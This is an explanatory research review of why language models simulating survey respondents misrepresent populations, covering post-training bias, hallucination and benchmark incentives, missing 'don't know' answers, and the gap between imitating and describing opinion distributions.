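|---|---|---|
| White | 38.5% to 44% | 57.8% |
| Black | 21% to 22.5% | 12.1% |
| Hispanic | 18% to 20% | 18.7% |
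| Asian | 14% to 17% | 5.9% |
| Others | 1.5% to 3% | 5.5% |

The model overestimated the Black population even though it had learned the real figures accurately. One possible reason is that training against bias over-corrected. Another is that the model spread people too evenly over the categories, which would also shrink the largest group and enlarge smaller ones. Neither explains why the smallest category, which includes American Indians and people of more than one race, came out too small. Zhou and colleagues did not compare the model with a version without post-training, so the cause is unclear.

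### Stereotypes that survive in indirect tasks

Training that changes a model's direct answers may leave the underlying associations in place. Chapala and colleagues summarise several studies in which models gave almost no stereotyped answers to direct questions but showed stereotypes in indirect tasks. For example, a model might reject the statement that women are worse at science but still make nearly every physicist in its stories a man.

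We'd expect this if post-training mostly covers direct questions. Preference training lowers the probability of a reply that states a stereotype, but a rater has no reason to mark down a story because its physicist is male. The stereotype only becomes visible across many stories, when most of the physicists are male, and raters judge one or two stories at a time.

Tam found something similar inside Llama 3.1. Using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, she identified a direction in the model's activations that separates Republican from Democratic text. Her 84 prompts' scores along this direction spanned 1.75 in the base model but only 0.40 in the post-trained model, which wrote neutral text. But the direction still distinguished the parties, and pushing the activations along it brought partisan text back. Because she found the direction in the post-trained model, the base model's scores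 are hard to interpret as partisan. The result also covers only one small model. Still, it shows that a model that writes neutral text hasn't necessarily lost its partisan associations.

Persona prompts can also bring stereotypes back. Research cited by Chapala and colleagues found that models asked to speak as members of a group may caricature it, especially if it is marginalised. A synthetic population can therefore express more tolerant opinions than real people do, even while its members talk in more stereotyped ways.

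### When a model should not match its population

Santurkar and colleagues note that a closer match with people is not always desirable, since some people hold racist views. If a landlord asked for help choosing between tenants, an assistant that reproduced the prejudices of landlords in general would help the landlord discriminate, however common those prejudices were.

A housing agency that wants to predict discrimination needs a model that reproduces landlords' prejudice. Suppose one landlord in five would turn away applicants with foreign names. A simulation built on a model that never does so would predict no discrimination, and the agency might cancel an inspection programme it needs. The agency would do better with a separate model fine-tuned on what landlords did, because landlords may hide their prejudice in a survey.

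However, fairness justifies only some of the differences between models and people. The reasons for an assistant not to insult minorities don't justify it taking a side on corporate tax, where developers have no need to suppress either side's views.

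## What does a model answer when it, or the population, does not know?

Training against prejudice can remove opinions that people hold. Models also make the opposite mistake and give answers that nobody in the training population gave. Researchers call it hallucination when a model presents a plausible but false or unsupported statement as fact. The objective that pulls a model towards its population also causes some hallucination, and common tests discourage developers from training it away. People often don't know the answer to a survey question either, so a synthetic respondent that imitates them should sometimes say it doesn't know.

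### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays to explain the statistics of hallucination. Birthdays follow no pattern, so learning a million of them doesn't help a model predict the next person's. It can learn only the dates that its training text contained.

A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how many people's birthdays are missing from the training text by counting the people whose birthday appears only once. If a fifth of a collector's butterflies are the only ones of their species in her collection, roughly a fifth of the next butterflies she catches will belong to species she doesn't have. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears just once, about 20% of further statements from the same sources would be about people whose birthday isn't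 in the text. A base model still gives dates for these people, because it has learned that writers often state a date and rarely write "I don't know". Each date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so the model gets about 0.2 × 364/365 = 19.9% of all birthday questions wrong.

That figure assumes the model remembers every date it has seen. Real models often forget a text they saw only once, so they should do worse.

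Kalai and colleagues prove a more general result by using the model to classify statements as true or false. They mix true statements with an equal number of random false ones, and classify a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If the model is calibrated and there are far more possible falsehoods than truths, the rate at which it generates false statements is at least about twice its classification error rate. A model cannot pick out the birthday of someone who never appears in its training data, so a calibrated model will generate some false birthdays.

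### When the bound holds

For facts without a pattern, the exact bound is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, s, is the share of them whose question appears exactly once, excluding examples that answer "I don't know". E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The bound holds with probability at least 99%.

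For birthdays, E is 364, so the second term subtracts about half a percentage point. The third term subtracts much more when data are scarce. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the formula guarantees an error rate of at least 18.0% for 100 million examples and 7.7% for one million, but it gives no guarantee for 10,000.

The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each question has one right answer that can be written only one way, and that users' questions cover people in the same proportions as the text does. Someone who asks only about Einstein and other famous people will see far fewer errors. Real training text contains mistakes, which would add to the error rate.

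Calibration is the condition developers can most easily break. Cross-entropy training tends to produce calibrated models, which keeps δ small. But an uncalibrated model can avoid hallucinating, for example by always answering "I don't know" or by reciting random passages from accurate training text. Kalai and colleagues therefore call hallucination inevitable only for base models, and post-training can teach a model to decline to answer.

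### Groups and topics with little text

The theorem doesn't apply directly to most survey questions. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the second term is 2 and the bound is useless. Opinions, unlike birthdays, also follow patterns, so a model trained on no text about Lutheran farmers in Manitoba can still make a reasonable guess from text about Lutherans, farmers and Manitoba.

Such a guess looks the same as an informed answer. A model's estimate that 62% of a group supports a policy may be based on dozens of polls of that group or on none.

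Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that models became much less accurate for people with less common combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans, though sampling error in the human data may account for some of this. A model that has learned how most Black Americans vote and what most Republicans think has learned conflicting patterns, with little text to show which ones hold for Black Republicans. Giving the models the same facts about each respondent in a different order could also shift the overall result by ten points or more.

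*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. For particular groups, the models' answers were less accurate than simply using the survey average. The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. On some questions, they erased real differences in people's access to services and exaggerated differences by education, sex and race. This may be because people write much more about how education and race divide opinion than about who can get a doctor's appointment, but the study did not trace the errors to the training text.

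The strongest model that Bang and colleagues tested did beat the national figure, perhaps partly because they asked for percentages directly, whereas Ratto used persona prompts.

Training data may also contain little about recent topics, and a model can't have learned about events after its training ended. Yet the models Bang and colleagues tested did no worse overall on polls taken after that point, although most of those polls came from countries where the models are generally more accurate. A question's date may matter less than whether pollsters have asked something similar before.

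### Ignorance that looks like disagreement

Asking a model the same factual question several times can show that it is guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong.

The same check fails for public opinion, because a divided population also produces scattered answers. If 90% of a town's residents share the same view of a planned bypass, but a model has no information about whether they are for or against it, the model's expected loss is lowest when it gives each answer a probability of 50%. A researcher who samples 100 synthetic residents will then get about 50 answers on each side, as if the town were evenly divided. Drawing more samples won't show how much of the split comes from the model's uncertainty about the population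 and how much comes from disagreement within it.

### Why chat models keep guessing

Post-training could teach models to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so its expected score is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer with some invented details.

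Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in each question and take away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a model that is 80% sure expects to lose a point by answering and should decline. At a target of 50%, a mistake costs one point and the same model should answer, for an expected gain of 0.6.

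The calculation shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of today's guessing it causes. Benchmarks can influence developers who never train on them, because developers can choose the versions of a model that score well. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without pressure to score well on benchmarks.

A smaller experiment shows that the reward for abstaining affects whether models guess or decline to answer. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on multiple-choice questions with four options, plus a fifth for declining to answer. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess averaged 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points. As questions became less familiar, models trained with a 3-point penalty for declining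 increasingly guessed at random, while those trained with no penalty for declining increasingly declined.

### Where the wrong answers come from

Kang and colleagues mainly studied which wrong answer a fine-tuned model gives. In their explanation, when fine-tuning examples cover things the base model doesn't know, the model can't easily learn which answer goes with each question, but it can still lower its loss by learning how often each answer occurs among those examples. They call answering from these frequencies a blind guess, and they predicted that the model would fall back on it whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

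To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice exam questions and on trivia. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by how badly the base model answered it after seeing a few examples. For the trivia, they drew 12 answers to each question from the base model and counted the wrong ones. They then changed only the answers attached to the unfamiliar training examples.

| Fine-tuning data | What the model did as new questions became less familiar |
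|---|---|
| Exam: answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D | Moved towards an even spread |
| Exam: answers to unfamiliar questions half B and half C | Moved towards half B and half C |
| Trivia: the true answer to every question | Gave more wrong answers |
| Trivia: "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions | Said "I don't know" more often |
| Trivia: the same number of "I don't know" answers, placed at random | Said "I don't know" about equally often throughout |

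The last two rows are the most useful for developers. "I don't know" appeared equally often in both models' training data, but only the model trained to give that answer to unfamiliar questions learned when to use it. Relabelling unfamiliar questions this way worked for short answers.

Longer answers are harder to relabel because a biography may combine familiar facts with unfamiliar ones. Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning for these answers, with a reward model designed not to overrate claims it couldn't assess reliably. The resulting biographies and plot summaries were more accurate than those from supervised fine-tuning or an ordinary reward model.

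The finding suggests one way survey fine-tuning could go wrong. Suppose the training data include several groups unfamiliar to the base model, and 70% of the people in those groups combined support a policy. For a new, equally unfamiliar group, the model may predict 70% support regardless of that group's views. Kang and colleagues did not test this on surveys, and their models are old and small. Researchers could check for it by comparing a model's errors on unfamiliar groups with the pooled answers of the unfamiliar groups in its training data.

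Their remedy would need changing for surveys, because respondents also answer "don't know". A model trained to give that answer for every unfamiliar group would make those groups look undecided. It would be better to keep the respondents' "don't know" among the answer options and report the model's own uncertainty separately, for example as a margin of error.

### When people don't know

Models tend to answer "don't know" less often than the people they simulate. Verasight polled 1,500 American adults in June 2025 and had several language models answer as the same people. According to FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), even the best model almost never answered "don't know", although about 3% of the people did.

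Three percent matters little for a question about the president, on whom most Americans have a view. On less familiar subjects, half the population's answers could be missing. The Pew Research Center's *What Americans Know About AI, Cybersecurity and Big Tech* (2023) reports a quiz of nine multiple-choice questions, each with the option "not sure". The share of adults who chose it ranged from 10%, on a question about secure passwords, to 53%, and was at least 40% on four questions.

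On one question, 23% of adults were right, 24% were wrong and 52% were not sure. A model that exactly matched the ratio of right to wrong answers but never answered "not sure" would give an estimate of 49% right, more than twice the true figure. The same can happen with opinions. If half the public has never thought about a trade treaty, a model that always picks a side attributes views to people who have none.

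How readily people admit that they don't know varies widely by question. Across the nine questions in the Pew quiz, 35% of the responses that weren't correct were wrong answers, and the rest were "not sure". That share ranged from 9% on the question about Facebook's change of name to 75% on a question that 39% of adults got wrong and 13% were unsure about.

No single rate of guessing would therefore suit a synthetic respondent. To be faithful, it would have to give wrong answers where people do and express uncertainty where they are unsure. Training a model to admit its own ignorance may not achieve this, because a model given a persona prompt has to answer as somebody else, and it may still give that persona an opinion on everything.

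### Personas that know too much

Synthetic respondents can also answer more questions correctly than the people they imitate. A model that can answer all nine Pew questions would have to withhold most of the correct answers to match an average adult, and it would have to get the hardest question right only 21% of the time.

Knowledge is harder to detect when it affects an opinion, because no answer is plainly wrong. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, avoided this problem by inventing items that no model could have learned about in training. They collected 178 obscure but real items, including dietary supplements, food additives and brands, and gave each an invented twin with a similar name. The twin of psyllium husk, a plant fibre, was "Psyllyer humb". They discarded any twin that one of the models claimed to recognise. Five models from OpenAI and Google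 then rated the items from 1 to 7, answering as people with little knowledge of the subject.

In the main test, the prompt stated that the person had never heard of the item. To check this, the researchers asked two of the models whether the person knew a real item, and neither answered yes in 96 questions. The models still rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher than their twins on average (95% interval 0.24 to 0.41). The gap was positive for every model, from 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.41 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

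For items with a bad record, the average gap was almost zero, but the gap differed greatly between subjects. The table gives the real item's rating minus its twin's.

| Subject | Items with a good record | Items with a bad record |
|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | +0.285 | −0.565 |
| Food additives | +0.505 | −0.153 |
| Skincare | +0.315 | +0.162 |
| Supplements | +0.328 | +0.184 |
| Brands | +0.505 | +0.631 |
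| Civic organisations | +0.052 | +0.244 |
| All subjects | +0.324 | +0.077 |

Two effects could produce this pattern. Knowing an item's record should raise the ratings of good items and lower those of bad ones, as happened with household chemicals, where the question was about the hazard itself. Merely recognising a real name should raise both, as happened with brands, where the question was about buying. If the effects add up and are equally strong for good and bad items, half the difference between the two columns measures the first effect and half their sum measures the second. For household chemicals, the effect of the record is (0.285 + 0.565)/2 = 0.425 and the effect of recognition is (0.285 − 0.565)/2 = −0.14. Recognising a name should not lower an item's rating, so the negative figure suggests that the split is only approximate.

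An error of a third of a point on a seven-point scale is small for one respondent, but the same model simulates every respondent, so a larger sample won't remove the error. Asking the personas whether they know the product won't reveal it either.

Some of the gap may not come from hidden knowledge. Someone who has never heard of psyllium can still tell from the word "husk" that it comes from a plant, while "humb" means nothing. Names do affect the ratings. Without a persona, the models rated the invented twins of good items 0.79 points higher than the invented twins of bad ones. People might therefore prefer the real names too. Lee and colleagues' experiment shows that the models treat real and invented items differently, but without human ratings to compare with, it can't show how far the models' ratings are from those of people who have heard of neither.

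## Can a model describe a population that it cannot imitate?

A chat model's description of a population is often much closer to real survey results than the same model's imitation of it. To get an imitation, a researcher has the model answer many times as one member of the population and counts the replies. To get a description, the researcher asks the model once, without a persona, what percentage of the population would give each answer.

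### One answer, 200 times

Jang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a very simple version of both tasks. They told it to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and repeated the request 200 times at temperature 1. It chose A every time. When they asked it to write out the distribution, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

The model's correct description is not very impressive, since it could have copied the percentages from the prompt. Its failure to imitate the population is more informative. When the researchers swapped the two percentages, all 200 answers changed to B. The instruction affected the model's choice, but only by determining which single option it picked.

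GPT-4o did much better when it could write several draws in one reply. It gave the same side about 95% of the time when asked for one fair coin flip per reply, but exactly equal numbers of heads and tails when asked for two. A model can balance a list because it can read the draws it has already written, but it can't see its separate replies. Lists of 20 draws also came out in nearly the same order each time, so the model was building a sequence with the right proportions rather than making 20 independent draws.

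Newer models have the same problem, though not all to the same degree. Jang and colleagues tested five more, and their lists of 20 were always within 0.05 of the target in total variation distance. Single draws were off by more than 0.20 in 21 of the 25 combinations of model and target. On the 70–30 choice, GPT-5.4 gave its more common answer 77% of the time, fairly close to 70%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer every time.

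### Why a higher temperature doesn't help

In the 70–30 task, GPT-4o's log-probabilities for A and B differed by 14.75, which made A about 2.5 million times as likely as B. Temperature divides this gap, so at temperature T the odds of A against B are

e^(14.75/T)

A 70–30 split means odds of 7 to 3, whose natural logarithm is 0.85, so T would have to be 14.75/0.85, or about 17. OpenAI allows a maximum T of 2. At that setting, B would appear only about once in 1,600 answers.

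Raising the maximum temperature would not solve the problem, because a higher temperature makes all the other tokens more likely too. Suppose there are 100,000 other tokens, each with a log-probability 25 below A's. At a temperature of 17, each of them would be nearly a quarter as likely as A, and fewer than one reply in 10,000 would begin with A or B.

A researcher could throw away the invalid replies, but would still need a different temperature for each question. For a choice with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the gap between GPT-4o's top two answers was 3.75, which requires a temperature of about 7. For a five-way choice whose largest shares were 40% and 30%, the gap was over 16, which requires a temperature of more than 55. The right temperature depends on the split, which the researcher in a real survey is still trying to find out.

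### From coin flips to opinions

Jang and colleagues then compared imitation and description on 100 Pew questions with five-point scales. For imitation, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 personas, each defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The average distance from Pew's results was 0.46. For description, the researchers asked GPT-4o once per question, without a persona, what percentage of the public would choose each answer, and the average distance fell to 0.22.

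Badly chosen personas don't explain the difference, because the distance was 0.48 even when the researchers copied the traits of people who had really answered each question. Description was also closer than imitation on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst (0.34 against 0.49), so its advantage isn't limited to questions the model describes well.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, found the same advantage for smaller groups. They divided Americans into 20 groups by race, sex and ideology, and asked GPT-4o-mini 84 policy questions. For each group and question, they compared one description with 20 individual replies. The description was closer to people's answers in 77.3% of the 1,680 cases. The individual replies also varied too little. Their standard deviation was 0.423 below people's on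 average, while that of the descriptions was 0.042 above.

Training on human behaviour can reverse the pattern. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on personality questionnaires and economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from people's first moves in the games, with all moves rescaled from 0 to 100.

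| Model | Imitation | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 |
| Centaur-70B, trained on behavioural data | 16.9 | 32.3 |

Centaur was better than the two chat models at imitating a range of people, but much worse at describing how people act. Fine-tuning a model on individual answers may therefore improve its imitations without improving its descriptions.

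The advantage of description also seems to be smaller in some recent models. Bang and colleagues compared direct percentages with the averaged answers of 16 personas. The percentages were worth 23.2 respondents and the personas 22.0 for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 20.3 and 16.0 for GPT-6.1 Sol. For the small open model Qwen3.5-9B, the personas were slightly ahead. This side test used different questions and personas, so it doesn't contradict the result for GPT-4o, but it is a reason not to apply the factor of two to every model.

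### Changing the question between replies

Some simulations need individual replies, such as a simulated town meeting where each resident has to say something the others can respond to. For these, Jang and colleagues suggest varying the prompt from one reply to the next. Each request uses one of four orders for the answer options, one of three question wordings, and one of three positions for the persona. With the same number of requests, this reduced the distance from Pew's results by 21%, from 0.46 to 0.36.

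The order and wording produced almost all of the improvement. On a subset of 13 questions, varying only the spacing, punctuation and opening words produced 13% of the gain, and raising the temperature to 1.5 gave about 15%.

But nearly any extra variety will help when the answers are this uniform. The model could just be responding to the order of the options, as the models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested did. Two checks suggest that option order doesn't explain all of the added variety. After the change, the correlation between the personas' Democratic-Republican gaps and the real gaps rose from 0.57 to 0.68 across 25 questions. Qwen3-8B's varied answers were also closer to its own descriptions (0.29) than to an even split (0.36). Neither result is conclusive, and I suspect that a fair amount of the added variety is noise.

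### Base models imitate, chat models estimate

If post-training causes the collapse, base models should be better at imitation. *Emulate or Estimate?*, from August 2026, tests this with three base models and their post-trained versions, on 59 Pew questions about economic matters. In the imitation task, each model answered 100 times in its own words, as if in an interview, and a separate model matched the replies to Pew's four answer options. In the estimation task, the models gave percentages.

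The table shows the total variation distance from people's answers, averaged over the general public and six groups.

| Model | Imitation, base | Imitation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base model imitated better in every pair, but the post-trained model estimated better in two pairs. In the 7-billion-parameter pair, the two models estimated almost equally well. Claude Opus 4.6, tested only on estimation, had an error of 0.142.

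An even split over the four options would score 0.271, and the base models' imitations were about as far from people's answers. They did beat the even split on Wasserstein distance (0.42 to 0.46 against 0.58), which counts near misses as smaller errors. All three post-trained models imitated people worse than an even split did, even at a temperature of 1.5. For someone who only needs percentages, the post-trained version was the better choice at the two larger sizes. Claude Opus 4.6 had about half the error of the even split.

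The two kinds of model also made opposite mistakes about how much groups differ. The researchers compared the answers of Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and people with high incomes, two groups at a time. Base models shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. Base models were also better at ranking the pairs by how far apart they were.

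Some of the shrinkage may come from errors in matching replies to options. The model that did the matching agreed with a human on 74% of a sample of replies. If its mistakes were random, they would make all groups look more alike. The base models' true differences between groups would then be larger than measured, and so would the post-trained models' exaggeration.

### An assistant playing a part?

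*Emulate or Estimate?* takes one explanation from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). On this account, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. A chat model with a persona prompt is then an assistant character playing a second character, such as a very conservative voter. If the assistant plays each part in its most recognisable form, members of the same group will sound too alike and different groups will sound too different. A request for percentages is an ordinary factual question, the kind an assistant is trained to answer, and involves no second character.

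The paper also gives a simpler explanation, that post-training just lowers entropy by concentrating probability on fewer answers. This alone could produce the exaggerated group differences. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another say yes, and post-training sharpens the model's answers as much as halving the temperature would. The shares become 69% and 31%, so the gap grows from 20 points to 38, close to the doubling that the researchers measured. Lower entropy would not harm a description, since a model can put all its probability on writing "60%".

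Jang and colleagues' other tests show that the collapse doesn't require a persona. When GPT-4o was given no persona and asked for a random number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of its replies. When it was also told not to choose 42, it chose 37 in 52%. Their finding that sampling gets worse at each stage of post-training fits either explanation.

Lower entropy doesn't explain why post-trained models usually estimate better, but these models may be better at following a request for percentages. *Emulate or Estimate?* proposes separating the two accounts by checking whether replies from different personas pass through the same internal representations. For now, I find the simpler account sufficient for most of the results.

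### Writing out the possibilities first

Verbalized sampling uses a model's description of a distribution to produce individual answers. The user asks for several possible replies, each with a probability, and a computer then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of five jokes with probabilities of 35%, 25%, 20%, 12% and 8%. An ordinary request would tend to return the same joke each time, but here the last joke is picked in 8% of draws. Because the random choice is made outside the model, the collapse of the model's own sampling no longer matters.

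On multiple-choice questions, this is practically the same as description, and Jang and colleagues found that the two methods' distances from Pew's results were almost identical (0.23 and 0.22). It is more useful for open questions, where the researcher has no list of answers to offer. But the stated probabilities are still only text the model has written, and they can be wrong.

Accurate percentages for each question also don't describe individual people, because drawing each answer separately loses the links between a person's answers. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) compromises by having the model state answer probabilities as each persona, then averaging them. Drawing one answer per question from each persona's probabilities would preserve the links that the persona's traits explain, but not the rest.

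### Training a model to sample what it states

In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried to fix the sampling itself with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. But no single answer to "choose A 70% of the time" is right or wrong, because only the whole group of answers can have the right proportions. If every answer in the group receives the group's score, GRPO has no differences to learn from.

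Their solution is to give each answer its own reward:

reward = 2 × (target share of this answer − its share among the other answers in the group)

Suppose the target is 70% A and 30% B, and a group of 64 answers contains 60 As and 4 Bs. For each A, 59 of the other 63 answers are also A, or 94%, so the reward is 2 × (0.70 − 0.94) = −0.47. For each B, 3 of the other 63 are also B, or 5%, so the reward is 2 × (0.30 − 0.05) = +0.50. Training therefore makes B more likely. As the group approaches 70–30, both rewards shrink towards zero. Arabi and colleagues prove that, apart from a small bias that GRPO introduces, training on average reduces the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the target.

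They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small chat model, and measured how much further its answers were from the target than a perfect sampler's would be. Their method reduced this excess distance from 0.589 to 0.376 on types of distribution that the model had not seen in training. Ordinary cross-entropy training on the same targets reduced it to 0.406 and did better on the distributions used in training, but it lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58% to 48%. Their method left that score unchanged. Verbalized sampling reached only 0.518, because a model this small wrote down the wrong probabilities.

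The researchers also trained the model to make one draw from a distribution given in the prompt, which was either a country's answers to an opinion question or the contents of an urn. On new prompts of these kinds, the training removed 80% to 92% of the excess distance, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by about two points.

Drawing from percentages given in the prompt is of limited use to a pollster, because anyone who has the percentages can draw from them with a random number generator. The more relevant result comes from prompts without the percentages, where the model had to infer them from the balls in the urn or the respondent's country. Training still removed 56% to 69% of the excess distance on these prompts. It is not yet known whether the method works as well on a large model with detailed personas.

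### Recalled, guessed or inferred?

Models could be better at description partly because they remember published results. Pew had published the results that Jang and colleagues used, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their survey came out before GPT-4o-mini's training ended. Remembering a result would help a model describe a population much more than imitate it, because a persona can't answer with a percentage. GPT-4o's average error of 0.22 rules out exact copying by the standard in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), but the model could still remember the results vaguely.

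A model can also describe a population more accurately than it imitates that population just by guessing. Suppose the public splits 60–40 and a model has no information about which side is ahead. If it describes the public as 50–50, its distance from the truth is 0.10. If it imitates the public by giving one answer every time, the distance is 0.40 at best and 0.60 at worst. The description is closer only because 50–50 is near 60–40 whichever side is ahead. This is why the even split is an important baseline, and why the post-trained Olmo 3 7B's estimates, at a distance of 0.285, are no evidence that it had any information about the groups it described.

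The polls that Bang and colleagues collected after the models' training had ended are a better test of both objections. No model could have memorised the results, and Bang and colleagues asked all but the three smallest models for percentages. The table compares the models' answers with three ways of guessing. The second way was possible for only 101 of the 250 questions and the third for only 24, so the comparisons with them are rough.

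| Source of the percentages | Worth in respondents |
|---|---|
| Even split | 5 |
| Average real answer to other questions with the same options | 13 |
| Another population's real answer to the same question | 17 |
| The two open models that gave percentages | 9 to 11 |
| The eleven GPT and Claude models | 14 to 49 |

The two open models' descriptions were better than an even split across the answer options, but no better than a guess based on how people usually use the same options. The best model's descriptions were much better than any of the guesses.

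Knowledge of older polls probably still helped. In a separate set of questions from one weekly poll, the best model was worth 75 respondents on questions asked more than once during the study and 28 on questions asked only once. But using earlier results to estimate a new one is inference, and a human expert would do the same.

These polls show that a strong model can describe opinions it has not seen reported. Bang and colleagues compared description with imitation only on the older, published surveys, so the polls don't show whether a model describes unreported opinions better than it imitates them.

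## How do these causes combine in a final answer, and can they be told apart?

Several causes can act on the same answer. Some push it in the same direction and others in opposite directions, so a small final error doesn't mean that each cause had a small effect.

### One population, four distortions

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50% of a population favour option A, 30% favour option B and 20% don't know, and that a base model has learned these shares exactly. Four things then happen in turn.

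| Stage | A | B | Don't know | Total variation distance from the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 |
| The model learns always to pick a side | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 0.20 |
| Preference training favours B | 38% | 62% | 0% | 0.32 |
| The user samples at temperature 0.5 | 27% | 73% | 0% | 0.43 |
| A tenth of replies recite a memorised A | 35% | 65% | 0% | 0.35 |

Removing "don't know" leaves A with 50 of the remaining 80 points, or 62.5%. Preference training then gives B a reward β higher than A's, which multiplies the odds of B against A by e, from 0.6 to 1.63. A temperature of 0.5 squares these odds to 2.66, which lowers A's share to 27.3%. Finally, if 10% of replies recite A and the rest follow this split, A's share is 10% + 0.9 × 27.3% ≈ 35%.

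Opinion B, held by 30% of the population, now appears in 65% of replies. Only preference training changed which opinion was ahead, but the low temperature then increased B's lead. Without preference training, the same temperature would have raised A from 62.5% to 74%. We therefore can't determine the size or even the direction of the error caused by a temperature of 0.5 without knowing what the earlier steps did.

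The memorised text brought the answer closer to the population, so removing it would improve the model in general but make its answer to this question worse.

The errors can also cancel exactly. If the reward gap had been only 0.26β, preference training would have lowered A's share to 56%, and the temperature would have raised it back to 62.5%, the true share among people with an opinion. A researcher who compared the model with a poll that left out "don't know" answers would find no error. On another question with the same split, where the reward favoured A by 0.26β, the two errors would add up to give A 82%.

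These causes are harder to separate in real models. For example, changing the temperature also changes the probability of a memorised answer, and one round of training can cause two of these errors at once.

Because errors can cancel, a correct total is weak evidence that a model simulates people well. Doudkin shows that a researcher can get a fairly accurate total without simulating anybody. In nine comparisons, he had a model answer as up to 500 personas, who could each choose several options, and then asked the same model directly for the percentages. The personas' totals were off by an average of 12.4 percentage points, and the direct estimates by 6.3. The direct estimates were more accurate in all nine comparisons.

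Even accurate answers about individuals can give a wrong result if the errors are related to what a researcher is studying. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation in which a model's labels were 90% accurate. When the labels replaced human ones in a regression, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

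### Two early attempts at a diagnosis

Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, named memorisation, hallucination and RLHF together as reasons models fail to behave like people. They tested eight models, all now long out of date, on a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels. Each player gets the amount they ask for, plus 20 more if it is exactly one shekel less than the other player's.

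The game measures how many steps ahead a player thinks. Someone who doesn't think about the other player asks for 20. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 asks for 19, someone who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on. The typical choice among the 108 people in the original experiment was 17.

GPT-4 answered 19 in all 1,000 sessions. Most of the other advanced models answered 19 or 20, while GPT-3.5's answers varied more than people's. Neither raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 nor using personas based on real participants made much difference.

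Only a fine-tuned GPT-4o gave answers that a statistical test couldn't distinguish from people's. But the researchers had trained it on 108 choices with the same distribution as the original players' choices, then compared its answers with that distribution. The result shows that the model could learn the distribution, but it doesn't show that the model would play a different game the way people do.

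The evidence for the three causes is uneven. To test for memorisation, Gao and colleagues asked the models to recite the rules of this game and of a much better-known one, in which players try to guess two thirds of the average guess. The models recited the better-known game's rules correctly 75% to 100% of the time, and this game's rules almost never. Earlier studies had found that models reasoned at least as deeply as people in the better-known game. Memory may explain some of that success, although a model can know a game's rules without knowing how people played it.

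The evidence about RLHF comes from the models' explanations of their choices. Claude 3 Opus sometimes said it asked for 20 out of fairness, which the researchers attribute to RLHF. Such explanations are unreliable. GPT-4 said it chose 19 to avoid losses, but it also chose 19 in a version of the game where lower requests cost nothing extra. Comparing base models with post-trained ones would have been a better test, but the study did not include base models. It also did not test hallucination separately, although several models misstated the rules when explaining their choices.

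Later work shows that GPT-4o could produce more varied play than it did by default. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) wrote prompts that described different depths of strategic reasoning and found the mixture that best matched the original players. The same mixture predicted people's choices in new versions of the game with 53% to 73% less error than the model without such prompts. Prompts based on historical figures or personality types could match people in one version but failed in others.

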